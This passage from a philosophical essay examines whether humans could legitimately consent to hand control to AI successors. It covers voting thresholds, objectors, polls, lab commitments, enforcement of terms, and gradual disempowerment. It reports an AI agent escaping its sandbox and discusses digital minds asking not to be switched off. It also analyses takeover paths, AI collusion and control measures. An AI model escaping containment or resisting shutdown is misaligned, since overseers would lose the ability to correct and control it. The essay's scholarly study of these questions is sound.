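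Valid consent doesn't require certainty. Patients can agree to an experimental drug if their doctors admit that they don't know whether it works. Voters could similarly accept a real risk that their successors are not what they seem, provided someone has told them how large the risk is, or that nobody knows. The comparison is limited, because a patient can usually stop taking the drug, while voters might not be able to reverse a handover.

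### Can anyone consent to give up all later choices?

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that nobody can be free to sell himself into slavery, because the principle of freedom cannot require that he should be "free not to be free". We normally leave a person's voluntary choices alone for the sake of his liberty, but a man who sells himself gives up all future use of that liberty in a single act, which defeats the purpose of letting him decide.

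Nozick disagreed, and thought a free system would let people sell themselves. On this view, if a man's life is his own, he can give it away, and a rule against doing so puts other people in charge of it. In *Harm to Self* (1986), the philosopher Joel Feinberg also held that competent adults have authority over their own lives, even when they use it badly. But he thought the state could still refuse to enforce slavery contracts, because it is hard to be sure that anyone has agreed to one voluntarily, and a mistake would be terrible. His reason for caution applies strongly to a handover, because people can currently verify little about an AI's motives or how its arguments have affected them.

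Giving up later choices also does not seem to invalidate consent by itself. A terminally ill woman who chooses an assisted death gives up every later choice, and many people who would never enforce a slavery contract think she is entitled to do so. One difference is that nobody owns her afterwards, and Mill's argument is most persuasive when a person's loss of freedom gives someone else power over them.

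That makes it a stronger objection to the control version of Vote than to the replacement version. In the replacement version, the last generation can keep making its own decisions until it dies, and it never lives under a master. In the control version, people live under successors they can't remove. This irrevocable transfer would leave them dominated in Pettit's sense, though they would not be slaves, since they would still choose their jobs, friends and beliefs. A defender can say that they have given up only a share in government, which most of them hardly used. But if the successors took away their other choices one by one, they could end up like Raz's man in the pit, who has enough food but makes only trivial decisions.

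The argument that binding ourselves can be an exercise of freedom supports a handover that lasts only as long as the danger it guards against. Ulysses ordered his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and to ignore him if he begged for release. People might similarly hand over control because they expect to be tempted into a catastrophic war. But Ulysses bound himself to get past one danger, and his crew untied him when the ship was out of earshot.

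People could instead transfer control for twenty years at a time and decide at the end of each term whether to renew. They would be delegating power, which avoids Mill's objection and lets them correct a mistake about the successors' motives. But a renewal would be valid only if people could govern themselves after saying no. They would have to keep training judges, engineers and administrators whom nobody needed at the time, and each generation might find that harder to justify.

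## Whose consent is needed and what is owed to those who refuse

Edith can sign away only her own property, and nobody can sign for humanity. Even if every voter is competent, informed and free to refuse, people still have to decide how many must agree before a handover goes ahead and what happens to those who say no.

### How many people have to agree

Under the strictest rule, unanimity, one person can stop a handover. A supermajority rule requires the consent of a smaller share, for example nine-tenths of the population. Governments could also decide, with one vote per state as in the UN General Assembly, or the developers could decide by themselves. The table shows how many of the world's eight billion people could be overruled under each rule, counting children as though they voted.

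| Rule | Who could block a handover | How many could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Anyone | Nobody |
| Nine-tenths of people | Just over a tenth of people | 800 million |
| Simple majority of people | Half of all people | Just under 4 billion |
| Two-thirds of UN member states | 65 of 193 governments | Over 7 billion |
| Developers' decision | The developers | Nearly everyone |

The figure for states is so high because most states are small. The 129 least populous members of the UN make up two-thirds of the membership but have only about 8% of the world's people. Some of their governments have never won a fair election, so they do not represent even those people. One advantage of deciding by treaty is that a treaty generally binds only the states that agree to it. Each people could then decide for itself, as Stilz thinks Libyans should. But one state's successors might not stay inside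 its borders, so the people of a state that refused could end up living under them anyway.

John Locke argued in 1689 that the people delegate power to a legislature, so it may make laws but may not give anyone else the power to make them. If he was right, governments could negotiate the terms of a handover but would need their populations to approve it.

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock explained how someone should choose between voting rules before knowing which side of later votes they will be on. If a few people can pass a decision, you will often have to live with decisions that harm you. This harm falls as the required share of votes rises, and disappears under unanimity because you can block anything. But the burden of reaching agreement grows, since there are more people to persuade and each of the last few can hold out for a bribe.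 The best rule minimizes the sum of the harm and the burden. Buchanan and Tullock saw nothing special about a simple majority, and expected people to want stricter rules for decisions that could take away their basic rights than for routine ones.

A toy formula shows how the trade-off works. Let *x* be the share of people whom the others can overrule. Suppose that the expected cost of losing is *L* × *x*, and that the cost of reaching agreement is *c* / *x*, which grows without limit as the rule approaches unanimity. The total is

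*L* × *x* + *c* / *x*,

and it is smallest when *x* is the square root of *c* / *L*. If *L* is four times *c*, the best *x* is a half, which means a simple majority. If *L* is a hundred times *c*, the best *x* is a tenth, so nine-tenths of people must agree. If *L* is ten thousand times *c*, 99% must agree.

An irreversible decision makes *L* larger. Suppose a simple majority is the right rule for choosing a government that lasts five years. If the choice lasted fifty years, *L* would be ten times as large, *x* would fall to about 16%, and the choice would need 84% support. A handover would bind people for the rest of their lives, and their descendants after them, so it would need still more support.

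The political scientist Douglas Rae objected in 1969 that this reasoning counts the proposals that pass against your wishes but ignores the ones you wanted that fail. For example, a man dying of a disease that AI successors could cure has a complaint if a small minority blocks them. Rae argued that if people are as likely to want a change as to oppose it, and lose as much either way, a simple majority is the best rule.

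Irreversibility upsets that balance, because supporters of a rejected handover can try again in ten years, but opponents of an approved one cannot reverse it. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that the difference is so clear, since humans have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. The author also does not find it obvious that leaving power with humans is less risky than giving it to AIs, because humans might later hand it over and AIs might hand it back.

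Keeping power and handing it over may carry risks of similar size, but they differ in who can correct a mistake. People who keep power can still hand it over later, but once they have handed it over, they need the successors' cooperation to get it back. Waiting also does harm that no later vote can undo, because people who are dying now will not live to see that vote. That harm is a good reason not to require unanimity, but not a good enough reason to hand over the world on a 51% vote.

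### The eight thousand who refuse

If everyone on Earth voted on a handover and all but one person in a million agreed, the majority would be larger than any free country has ever produced on a disputed question, but about eight thousand people would still have refused. Under a unanimity rule, any one of them could block the handover. Some would have thought hard about it, while others would have voted no by mistake or in the hope of being paid to change their minds. In practice, requiring unanimity means that a handover will never happen. Someone who thinks humanity should never hand over can welcome this, but it would be more honest to defend that view directly.

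If the others go ahead, are the eight thousand being superseded against their will? Their case seems much more like ordinary democracy than like a dictator passing control to an AI, because nearly everybody is choosing on behalf of a few, rather than one person choosing on behalf of everybody.

In 1948 Newfoundland, which had once governed itself, voted by 52.3% to 47.7% to join Canada. The losing side never agreed to join, but few people would say that Canada had conquered them. They could vote in Canadian elections, sue the government in independent courts, and campaign to leave. A majority's right to bind the minority depends partly on the minority keeping such powers. People accept a government they voted against because they will get another chance to remove it. An irrevocable handover to AI would end those chances, so people who voted against it would lack the usual reason to accept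 the result.

The eight thousand therefore have not consented, and for them the handover is a supersession. This is true however large the majority is, because people cannot consent on their neighbours' behalf. But the size of the majority can affect whether the others may go ahead without the eight thousand's consent. Governments tax people who never agreed to pay, and most of us do not think that a handful of objectors should be able to deny billions of people something they badly want. A veto would give the eight thousand a great deal of power over everyone else.

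It would be better if the majority could go ahead without taking the objectors with them. This is fairly easy in the replacement version, because the eight thousand objectors can go on having children, but then Homo sapiens survives. A replacement that respects every refusal is complete only if nobody wants children, which is very unlikely among eight billion people.

The control version is harder because nobody can keep a share in governing the world after everyone else has given theirs up. At most, the objectors can keep a share in governing somewhere smaller.

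### People who cannot vote

About 2.4 billion people are under eighteen, and on average they would live under the successors longer than the people who voted. Parents can consent to a child's operation because the child needs it, but that does not entitle them to give away every political choice the child would have had as an adult. Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a "right to an open future", meaning that adults should not close off decisions the children could later make for themselves.

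Holding two votes, twenty years apart, would let everyone who was a child at the first vote take part in the second, though babies born in between still could not. The replacement version, in which people stop having children, avoids this problem. Twenty years after the last birth, every living human would be old enough to vote, and the youngest could still have children if the vote went against replacement.

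Future people are harder to include in the control version. Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in 1789 that the earth belongs to the living, and calculated from mortality tables that every constitution should expire after nineteen years. No generation has agreed to the institutions it was born into, so it cannot be wrong merely to leave our descendants a government they did not choose. But they could not change an irrevocable handover as they can change other institutions we leave them, which is another reason to transfer control only for renewable terms.

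The dead cannot vote either. More than a hundred billion people have lived and died, so their votes would outnumber those of the living by more than ten to one, and we would have to guess what they thought about machine intelligence. It makes more sense for the living to treat the projects of the dead as reasons to weigh in their own decision. An executor similarly carries out a dead person's wishes without pretending that the person is still alive. The voters could, for example, make it a term of the handover that the successors look after the charts, songs and unfinished proofs that people left behind.

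Any digital minds that exist at the time of the vote are affected as much as anyone, so it would be unfair to leave them out. But they would be voting on whether to inherit the world, and developers could create more of them before the vote. Stilz's point about Libya and France suggests that humans and digital minds could vote separately, with the handover going ahead only if both populations agreed. Humans would then decide whether to give up power, and the digital minds would decide whether to accept it. The digital minds might not want to govern the world, and building them for that purpose does not amount to getting their consent.

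Voters may also disagree about whether digital minds exist at all. For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), 51 experts forecast what share of citizens would believe they exist ten years after the first one is created. The median forecast was 60%. If that is right, as many as two in five voters might believe that the machines replacing them felt nothing, or be unsure whether they did.

### What the public thinks

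Pollsters in 2025 and 2026 mostly asked whether companies should build very powerful AI, and asked about succession only indirectly. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The pollsters described "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks, said that proponents expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks, and then asked how it should be developed.

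The pollsters classed 64% of people as "not bought in", made up of the 30% who thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI and the 34% who would allow it only after someone had confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe. Another 16% were "bought in", meaning they wanted development to follow normal business processes or to go as fast as possible. The rest were ambiguous or unsure.

A company that wants to build superhuman AI could see the 34% as potential supporters. But they do not support a handover, because they set human control as a condition and a handover would end it. So nearly two-thirds of those surveyed in 2025 opposed building superhuman AI that humans could not control. Their views might change after a long debate about successors they had reason to trust.

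In the same survey, 65% of people said that replacing human decision-making was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and 66% said the same of possible human extinction. But 23% called extinction a *bad* reason. Some of them may be successionists, but more likely many thought extinction too improbable to worry about, or were confused by the phrase "bad reason not to develop". Among people who did well on a quiz about what AI can already do, 79% called extinction a good reason, compared with 48% of those who did badly.

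Most respondents (58%) thought that ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop superhuman AI. And 67% expected somebody to develop it, including many who did not want that future.

The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development, published these results as *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Regulation and prohibition are different wishes, and a later poll suggests that support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative offered. For the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), pollsters asked 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 to choose between pairs of policies. Given a choice between mandatory safety standards and a ban on more powerful systems, 66% chose standards and 21% chose the ban, according to the institute's web summary, *The AI Safety Majority*.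 Given a choice between a temporary ban and no rules, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no rules.

A referendum on AI successors would face the same problem. People might vote yes if the only alternative on the ballot were an uncontrolled race between companies, but no if they could choose strictly regulated AI under human control.

Surveys about AI in general show milder opposition. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 49.5% of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of the benefits, and 46.2% disagreed that humanity should not have the power to create it. But accepting the creation of AI does not imply consent to obey it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found that 72% of American adults had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, yet Americans still preferred humans to make consequential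 decisions.

The Vox reporter who attended the "Worthy Successor" symposium guessed that an average person would find the answers given there repugnant. The surveys fit this guess but do not test it, because their questions were about the danger of extinction, not about handing over to successors who deserve it. The surveys also come from the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population.

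### Who is deciding now

In practice, a few companies are deciding how capable AI becomes, within whatever limits governments set. One is OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, warned in a *New York Times* interview on 18 November 2026 that control could pass to AI by accident or by design, and called handing it over a "terrible idea", according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026).

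Twelve days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They gave human control as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable it becomes relative to people. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future in doing so, and that every leading laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the two want laboratories to agree on capability thresholds and pass each one only after showing they have enough safeguards. Altman and Brockman do not say where the first threshold should be, who would check, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

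Taken literally, their commitment rules out Vote as well as Takeover, since people surrender control in both. But they also say society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. If society chose a handover, OpenAI could decline to take part, as a doctor may decline to perform a legal operation, but its refusal would not entitle it to stop everyone else.

For now, the company applies its own commitment. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from its sandbox. The pause may have been wise, but nobody outside the company had to agree to it or could have insisted on it. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI wrote that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds and defaults for AI systems, and admitted that it did not yet know how to design a way for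 them to do so. In June 2026 Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international body that could slow development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. Such a body could at least give people time to decide.

A developer needs much less authority to decline to build AI successors than to build them, because declining leaves everyone else free to decide later, while building them may settle the matter for people who never heard of the decision. Altman and Brockman therefore need nobody's permission to keep their promise. The public would still be unwise to rely on it, because the company can reverse its decision and not all of its competitors have made the same promise.

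A law would be harder to abandon. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress that would permanently prohibit artificial superintelligence. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules, make it US policy to seek a worldwide ban, and punish violators with up to twenty years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

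The ban applies to good successors as well as bad ones, because it defines AIs by what they can do, not by what they want or whether anyone has agreed to them. Someone who hopes for a worthy successor could complain that Congress would be refusing on their behalf, and on behalf of the 96% of humanity that lives outside the United States. The complaint is fair but limited, because "permanently" means until another Congress repeals the law, and supporters of succession could keep campaigning for that. Opponents could not undo succession once AIs had taken over.

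### Dividing the world between those who agree and those who refuse

Bentham's Bulldog suggests a compromise in which humans keep unrestricted control of the solar system and a large share of resources, while AIs decide how to use the rest of the universe. Most people care mainly about what happens on and around Earth, and reaching distant stars would take a very long time. Our galaxy alone has at least a hundred billion stars, so the AIs would give up very little. Bentham's Bulldog thinks most people would be content with this as long as nobody did anything too ghastly in space, such as building giant torture chambers, but concedes that some morally optimal uses of space might also horrify them.

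People would keep more under this arrangement than under most handovers, since they would still make all the decisions that affect their daily lives. Carlsmith argues that distant galaxies are not ours, which suggests that humanity would also be giving up little it had a right to. The drawback, according to the author, is that humans could go on making serious moral mistakes nearby, such as keeping factory farms or mistreating any digital minds that lived among them.

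A related idea is to give humans and digital minds separate jurisdictions, as countries have now. Humans might govern Earth while digital minds governed themselves elsewhere. A digital mind could visit Earth, work there and trade with people, but it could vote only at home, and the same would apply to a human living among digital minds. This arrangement would respect each population's right to self-determination, and humans could not lose control of their affairs merely because digital minds outnumbered them.

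This would be hard to set up fairly. The first digital minds would presumably live in data centres on Earth, among people they knew and worked with. Moving them all into space, or denying them a vote in the only place they had ever lived, would wrong them much as it would wrong immigrants' children. Perhaps some regions of Earth would have to belong to them or be shared with humans.

Neither proposal is designed to handle disagreement among people. If humanity as a whole keeps the solar system, the eight thousand objectors get what they want, but the billions who would like AIs to govern their cities do not. The majority could instead hand over most of Earth and leave the objectors a territory of their own. Eight thousand people are enough to govern themselves, since Tuvalu, a member of the UN, has only about ten thousand.

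But Tuvaluans share a language and a history, while the objectors would come from all over the world and would have to leave their homes to live together. A community that small also cannot train all its own surgeons or make its own computer chips. If refusing meant exile and poor medical care, many people would agree to the handover to avoid them, and their agreement would count for little as consent.

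The majority would owe the objectors more than an empty territory to live in. A reasonable standard is that the objectors should live at least as well as before the vote, with similar medicine, schools and contact with their families, and should still govern themselves. They would not be entitled to everything the successors could offer, since they turned that down. Their children should be free to leave when they grow up, because they did not choose to live there, just as other children did not choose the successors.

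### What would enforce the terms

The successors would have to keep all these promises of protection after becoming far stronger than the people they had promised to protect. In the Treaty of Fort Laramie of 1868, the United States guaranteed the Black Hills to the Sioux. Prospectors found gold there six years later, and in 1877 Congress took the land. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million in compensation, which the Sioux have refused because they want the land. Even with a signed treaty, the Sioux waited a century to win their case, and the ruling came from a court of the country that had broken the promise.

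Successors as good as those in the four cases would keep their word. The usual reassurance about less perfect successors is that they would give up very little by keeping the promise, but how much they would give up depends on what they care about. Less than a two-billionth of the Sun's light falls on Earth, so an AI that wanted to create as many happy minds as possible might ask why humans needed the rest. It might then ask why they needed Earth, since using Earth too would allow it to create even more happy minds.

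Humans could keep some means of forcing the successors to comply, such as control over their power supply. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, argues that such coercion cannot last. Threatening an AI works only while humans know more than it does and can physically stop it, and she thinks they cannot keep either advantage over faster, more intelligent systems. She proposes that humans and AIs instead agree to a social contract that both have reason to keep because both benefit.

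A contract of this kind could work well while AIs still need people to build their chips and run their power plants. It is less promising after a handover. If the successors no longer need anything from humans, they gain nothing by keeping the contract, so they would keep it only if they valued keeping promises, or valued people, for reasons other than self-interest.

Rival AIs might be better enforcers. Bentham's Bulldog proposes handing over jointly to several developers' AIs, to stop companies from building AIs that serve only their makers. A plan would go ahead only if all the AIs agreed to it, and human and AI investigators would watch for collusion. The same arrangement could protect a human territory, since one honest AI could refuse to join the others in breaking the treaty. But its refusal would protect people only if it were strong enough to resist the others and willing to do so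 for people who could offer it nothing.

The successors might also have a selfish reason to keep their promises. If they expected to build still more capable AIs and be succeeded by them, they might want to establish that successors honour promises made to their predecessors. This would offer some protection, but it assumes that the next AIs would care how the previous ones had behaved.

People can improve the chances that the successors will keep their promises by having them keep smaller ones first, while humans can still take power back. Once humans can't, nobody could make the successors keep the rest. Voters who understood this could still agree to trust them, as patients agree to trust a surgeon before going under anaesthetic. The eight thousand would depend on the same promises without having agreed to trust anyone.

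## Gradual transfers of power that nobody decided on

In Drift, nobody votes on whether to hand power to AIs, so nobody refuses and there are no agreed terms for the successors to keep. Humans hand over firms, courts and ministries one at a time, each for a sensible reason, until they no longer decide anything important. This is a supersession because nobody agreed to the whole transfer. But nobody seized power, and the people who lost it made most of the transfers themselves, so it is harder to say whether anyone wronged them, or who did.

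### Institutions that stop needing people

Suppose a government department is two years behind with disability claims and lets an AI system decide the simple ones. The system is faster than the staff and makes fewer mistakes, so the department gives it the difficult claims too, and later asks it to draft the rules. The claimants are happy, and they would have good reason to complain if a minister gave the work back to the staff.

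Kulveit and colleagues argue that many decisions like these could together end human influence. People steer the economy, culture and the state explicitly, for example by voting, and also implicitly, because these systems cannot run without people. When people do most of the work, they earn most of the income and spend it on things they want. This implicit influence may be stronger than the explicit kind, but it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

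Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they have had reasons to educate people and keep them fairly content. They also depend on police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future AI-run state to "rentier states", which live off oil or similar income. These states need little from their citizens, who take less part in politics. Their rulers can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. If AIs did most of the work and the policing, every government could be in that position.

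The comparison has limits. Norway has earned enormous sums from oil and is still a democracy, so institutions can outlast some of the need that shaped them. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it still relies on human police and civil servants.

People might notice what was happening and still fail to stop it. A firm that keeps humans in charge may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a country that does so may fall behind its rivals. Some remedies also shift the problem elsewhere. If a state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people may be no poorer, but the state no longer depends on them for revenue, so it has less reason to listen to them.

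Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while their influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to get even land, energy and food. Good successors would prevent absolute disempowerment, so Drift involves only the relative kind. But firms and governments in Drift have a reason to choose AIs that are cheap and fast, and no particular reason to choose wise ones. The assumption that the successors are good is therefore less plausible in Drift than in Vote, where people examine them first.

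*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stopped improving before it could replace most workers, institutions would still need people and Drift would end partway. The argument for Drift does depend on continued progress, but recent advances give little reason to count on a halt.

### Giving rights to digital minds

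The first route depends on profit and convenience. People could also lose control by following their consciences.

Some digital minds might be content to serve, but others might want what people want, including wages and not being owned. Companies could build the second kind deliberately, because a companion that doesn't mind being deleted is a poor imitation of a friend, and a copy of a woman's late husband would not be much like him if it were happy to be her property. Refusing such a mind's request not to be switched off looks cruel, and refusing its request for pay looks like slavery. Once it has a job and pays taxes, it is hard to explain why it may not vote. A court might grant such rights before any parliament did, by ruling that an existing law against discrimination covers digital minds.

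Digital minds could gradually gain power without deceiving anyone or having values unlike ours. They could outwork people, and some might become very rich, although cheap copying could also push their wages down to the cost of chips and electricity. Votes might be a more reliable source of power, because each new copy could add a vote.

The experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* did not expect the public to go this far quickly. Their median forecast was that, ten years after the first digital mind, 50% of citizens would want digital minds to have basic protection from harm and 30% would want them to have civil rights as well, such as owning themselves. Only a tenth of the experts expected a majority to support civil rights. The experts answered on the instructed assumption that the first digital mind would arrive by 2040, and the sample probably overrepresented people who consider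 digital minds likely or important.

American opinion may already be close to these forecasts. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) cites a national survey in which one in five adults believed that some AI systems are sentient now, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. Legal rights could mean much less than the right to vote, so the survey does not show that the experts were too cautious. If the experts are right, digital minds would lose an early referendum on civil rights and would have to gain those rights through courts and legislatures or wait for opinion to change.

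### How a minority becomes a majority

Suppose the world gives the vote to one million digital minds, their number doubles every year, and the number of humans stays at eight billion. After *n* years there are 2ⁿ million digital minds, so they outnumber humans once 2ⁿ exceeds 8,000. This takes thirteen years, since 2¹² is 4,096 and 2¹³ is 8,192. This calculation counts every human as a voter, including children.

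| Years after the law | Digital minds | Share of all voters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 0.01% |
| 5 | 32 million | 0.4% |
| 9 | 512 million | 6% |
| 11 | 2 billion | 20% |
| 12 | 4.1 billion | 34% |
| 13 | 8.2 billion | 51% |

For most of this period the digital minds look like a small minority. If elections were held in the ninth and thirteenth years, they would go from 6% of voters in the first to a majority in the second. People might have argued about digital rights in every campaign without ever voting on whether to hand over power.

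Yearly doubling is an assumption, and some forecasts are faster while others are slower. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, the median forecasts were that digital minds would match the welfare capacity of a million humans within two years of the first one, and of a billion humans within five. That thousandfold increase in three years means doubling about every four months. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, suggests there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, which is closer to one doubling every five years and would give people decades to respond. His range covers several orders of magnitude, and he counts AI systems with traits such as stable goals and a coherent personality, whether or not they feel anything.

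It is also unclear how to count AIs as voters. Shiller notes that one model on one cluster of chips might act as a hundred different virtual friends. An electoral law would have to treat this as one voter or a hundred, and the committee drafting the definition might decide who governs while thinking the question was only technical.

A law that gave digital minds the vote would leave the number of future voters to whoever could afford to make more of these minds. When the British Parliament extended the vote to women, it knew what it was deciding, because those women already existed and it could work out the effect. In 1918 it gave the vote to nearly all men at twenty-one but only to some women over thirty, an unjust restriction meant partly to keep women from being the majority of voters. In 1928 it gave women the vote on equal terms, knowing that they would then be the majority.

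### Whether voluntary steps add up to a voluntary result

Robert Nozick held that whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just. The philosopher G. A. Cohen explained that, on this principle, a step is just if nobody uses force or fraud. Nozick was writing about property, but a defender of Drift could say the same about power. On this view, if people had a right to run their own institutions, and nobody forced or tricked them into delegating, they have no complaint about the result.

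*Just Transfer* (2005), a blog post on the principle, objects that accident or ignorance can also produce an unjust situation. A widow might sell an old painting for £20 when neither she nor the buyer knows that it is worth millions. Nobody lied to her, but she didn't knowingly give up a fortune. People in Drift are in a similar position. The department knows that it is giving up the disability claims, but not that it is also giving up one part of human control over the future.

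Consent also covers only the people who give it. A thousand farmers who each sink a lawful well on their own land may together leave the nearby town without water, even though the townspeople never agreed to this. Similarly, a bank that agrees to replace its own loan officers cannot consent on everyone else's behalf to an economy that no longer needs people.

Some steps in a gradual transfer of power are not voluntary. Olsaretti defines a choice as non-voluntary if a person makes it because she has no acceptable alternative. By that definition, a manager who automates her firm because it would otherwise go bankrupt makes a non-voluntary choice, even though nobody has threatened her.

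People don't have to vote on every large change. English speakers gradually stopped saying "thou" without anyone deciding they should, and nobody thinks this wronged them. But the change gave nobody power over them, and any group that missed the word could keep using it. People who lose control of their courts and armies cannot take it back whenever they like.

The replacement version of Drift comes closer to being voluntary. If women had one child each on average, each generation would be about half the size of the last, and thirteen halvings would reduce eight billion people to just under a million. This is the doubling example in reverse, but at thirty years a generation it would take almost four centuries. Couples do not wrong their neighbours by having one child or none, and the neighbours have no right to make them have more. Humanity would still not have decided to die out, and the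 last few million people might regret it. But people would have had many generations to discuss the decline and encourage larger families if they wanted to.

### Does going along with something amount to consent?

Hardly anyone has ever formally agreed to be governed. In the *Second Treatise of Government*, John Locke argued that people still consent tacitly to a country's laws if they own land there, lodge there for a week or merely travel on its highways. By the same reasoning, people who use AI-run hospitals, courts and roads might have consented to AI rule.

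Locke's limits on tacit consent make it a poor defence of Drift. He thought the obligation ended when a person gave up his land and left, and that parents could not bind their children. He also thought tacit consent did not make someone a member of the society, just as staying in a house does not make a guest part of the family. So a woman who takes a dispute to an AI judge may have to accept the verdict, but she has not given up her say, or her daughter's, in who runs the courts.

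David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract*, denied that staying in a country shows even this much consent. He argued that a poor artisan who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day has no real choice about leaving. Hume compared him to a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and would drown if he left, so staying aboard doesn't show that he consents to the captain's authority. Hume also thought that people can consent tacitly only if they believe the matter depends on their choice. His best example of tacit consent was a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws. People in Drift are more like the sleeping man, because they never saw the whole arrangement before they were in it and have nowhere else to go.

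But Hume also argued that almost every government had begun with conquest or usurpation, and that people had come to accept their rulers through habit, even though he called consent the best foundation a government could have. On his view, AI successors who gained power gradually, without anyone deciding they should, might eventually deserve obedience as much as most kings did. That may be right, but the transfer still would not be voluntary, because people can have good reasons to obey a government they never chose.

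Hume described something like Drift. He imagined early chieftains who could not force anyone to obey and stepped in only when a problem arose. Because this was useful, it happened more often, until people obeyed out of habit. Hume called their acquiescence voluntary "and therefore precarious", since they could withdraw it. Locke told a similar story about peoples who trusted one man to rule without limiting his power, then found ways to restrain his successors when they abused it. In both stories the ruler needed his subjects. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, withdrawing obedience would no longer threaten the AIs' power once they could manage without it.

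Puryear (2019), who defends Locke's side in *Consent by Residence*, thinks people can consent without meaning to. He describes a host who announces that anyone still at the party after ten o'clock agrees to help pay for the cleaning. A guest who hears this but loses track of the time while talking still owes the money. On his account, she need not even realise that staying counts as agreeing, provided someone could reasonably expect her to know.

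If he is right, people who ignored clear warnings about Drift might have consented to it, and Kulveit and colleagues have already published such a warning. But warning that something may happen is different from announcing that silence will count as agreement. The host also owns the house, gives a deadline, and lets people go home, whereas in Drift nobody is entitled to set the terms, there is no deadline, and people have nowhere else to go. Puryear argues that people can stay somewhere voluntarily even if they could not have left. If so, people in Drift would be like Wendy, who is happy inside her fence but has never given anyone permission to keep it there.

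### The comparison with younger generations

Another defence of Drift is that we already accept something very similar. Bentham's Bulldog points out that each new generation eventually makes most of society's decisions, although nobody deliberately chooses to hand power to it.

As with parents and children, a change of rulers can be legitimate without a vote. But generational change has features that Drift may lack.

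Human generations replace each other slowly. If people vote for about sixty years, roughly one voter in sixty is new each year, and half the electorate changes in thirty years. In the doubling example, digital minds go from 6% of voters to a majority in four years. Hume noted that human generations overlap, unlike those of silkworms and butterflies, so young people grow up under existing institutions and mostly keep them. Digital minds might also respect those institutions, but a billion of them could arrive at once, already adults.

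Young people have a selfish reason to treat pensioners fairly, because they will need pensions themselves one day. AI successors will never become human, so they would need other reasons to treat us well. People who lose influence in old age have also usually had their turn at holding it, after taking over from the generation before. Children born after a transfer to AI successors would never have a turn.

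Like the family analogy, the comparison supports some political rights for digital minds who already live among us, but it doesn't justify creating a billion more of them before the next election or letting a claims system that has no feelings write the law.

### What could turn drift into a choice

People could make a gradual transfer voluntary if they could foresee its total effect while they could still stop it, and if an institution had the power to stop it on their behalf. Agreeing to each step separately would not make the whole transfer voluntary.

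People would need to measure their loss of influence to foresee where it was leading. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of output produced by AIs, how many major corporate decisions AIs make, how much money they spend unsupervised, and whether laws are becoming too complicated for humans to follow. They regard the location of the tipping points as an open question. Without some idea of where those points are, people might see from the figures that human influence was falling but not know when to worry.

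People could lose the chance to stop a gradual transfer of power well before they lose control. Suppose a judge needs fifteen years of training and practice, and a country's last human judges will retire in ten. The courts still have human judges, but it is already too late to train replacements before they retire. People would have had to decide to start training new judges at least five years earlier, when the problem was much harder to see.

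Bentham's Bulldog thinks even a gradual handoff would include some distinct decisions, such as giving AIs control of the legal system, and that these would be natural occasions for a vote. That seems right if AIs gain power through legal rights, because somebody has to pass a law or make a ruling before digital minds can vote. It is less convincing if humans delegate their power to AIs. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who keep the final say but rely on AIs to tell them which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is. In that case, there might be no particular day on which control of the legal system passed to AIs.

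Somebody must also be able to act on the warning. Chin and colleagues count a group as having lost control if its members can no longer come together to choose goals. Humanity has no body that could halt delegation everywhere, and a single country that halted it might only become poorer and weaker than its neighbours. Kulveit and colleagues believe it is still possible to intervene, but they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because people will try harder to get round them as they become more burdensome.

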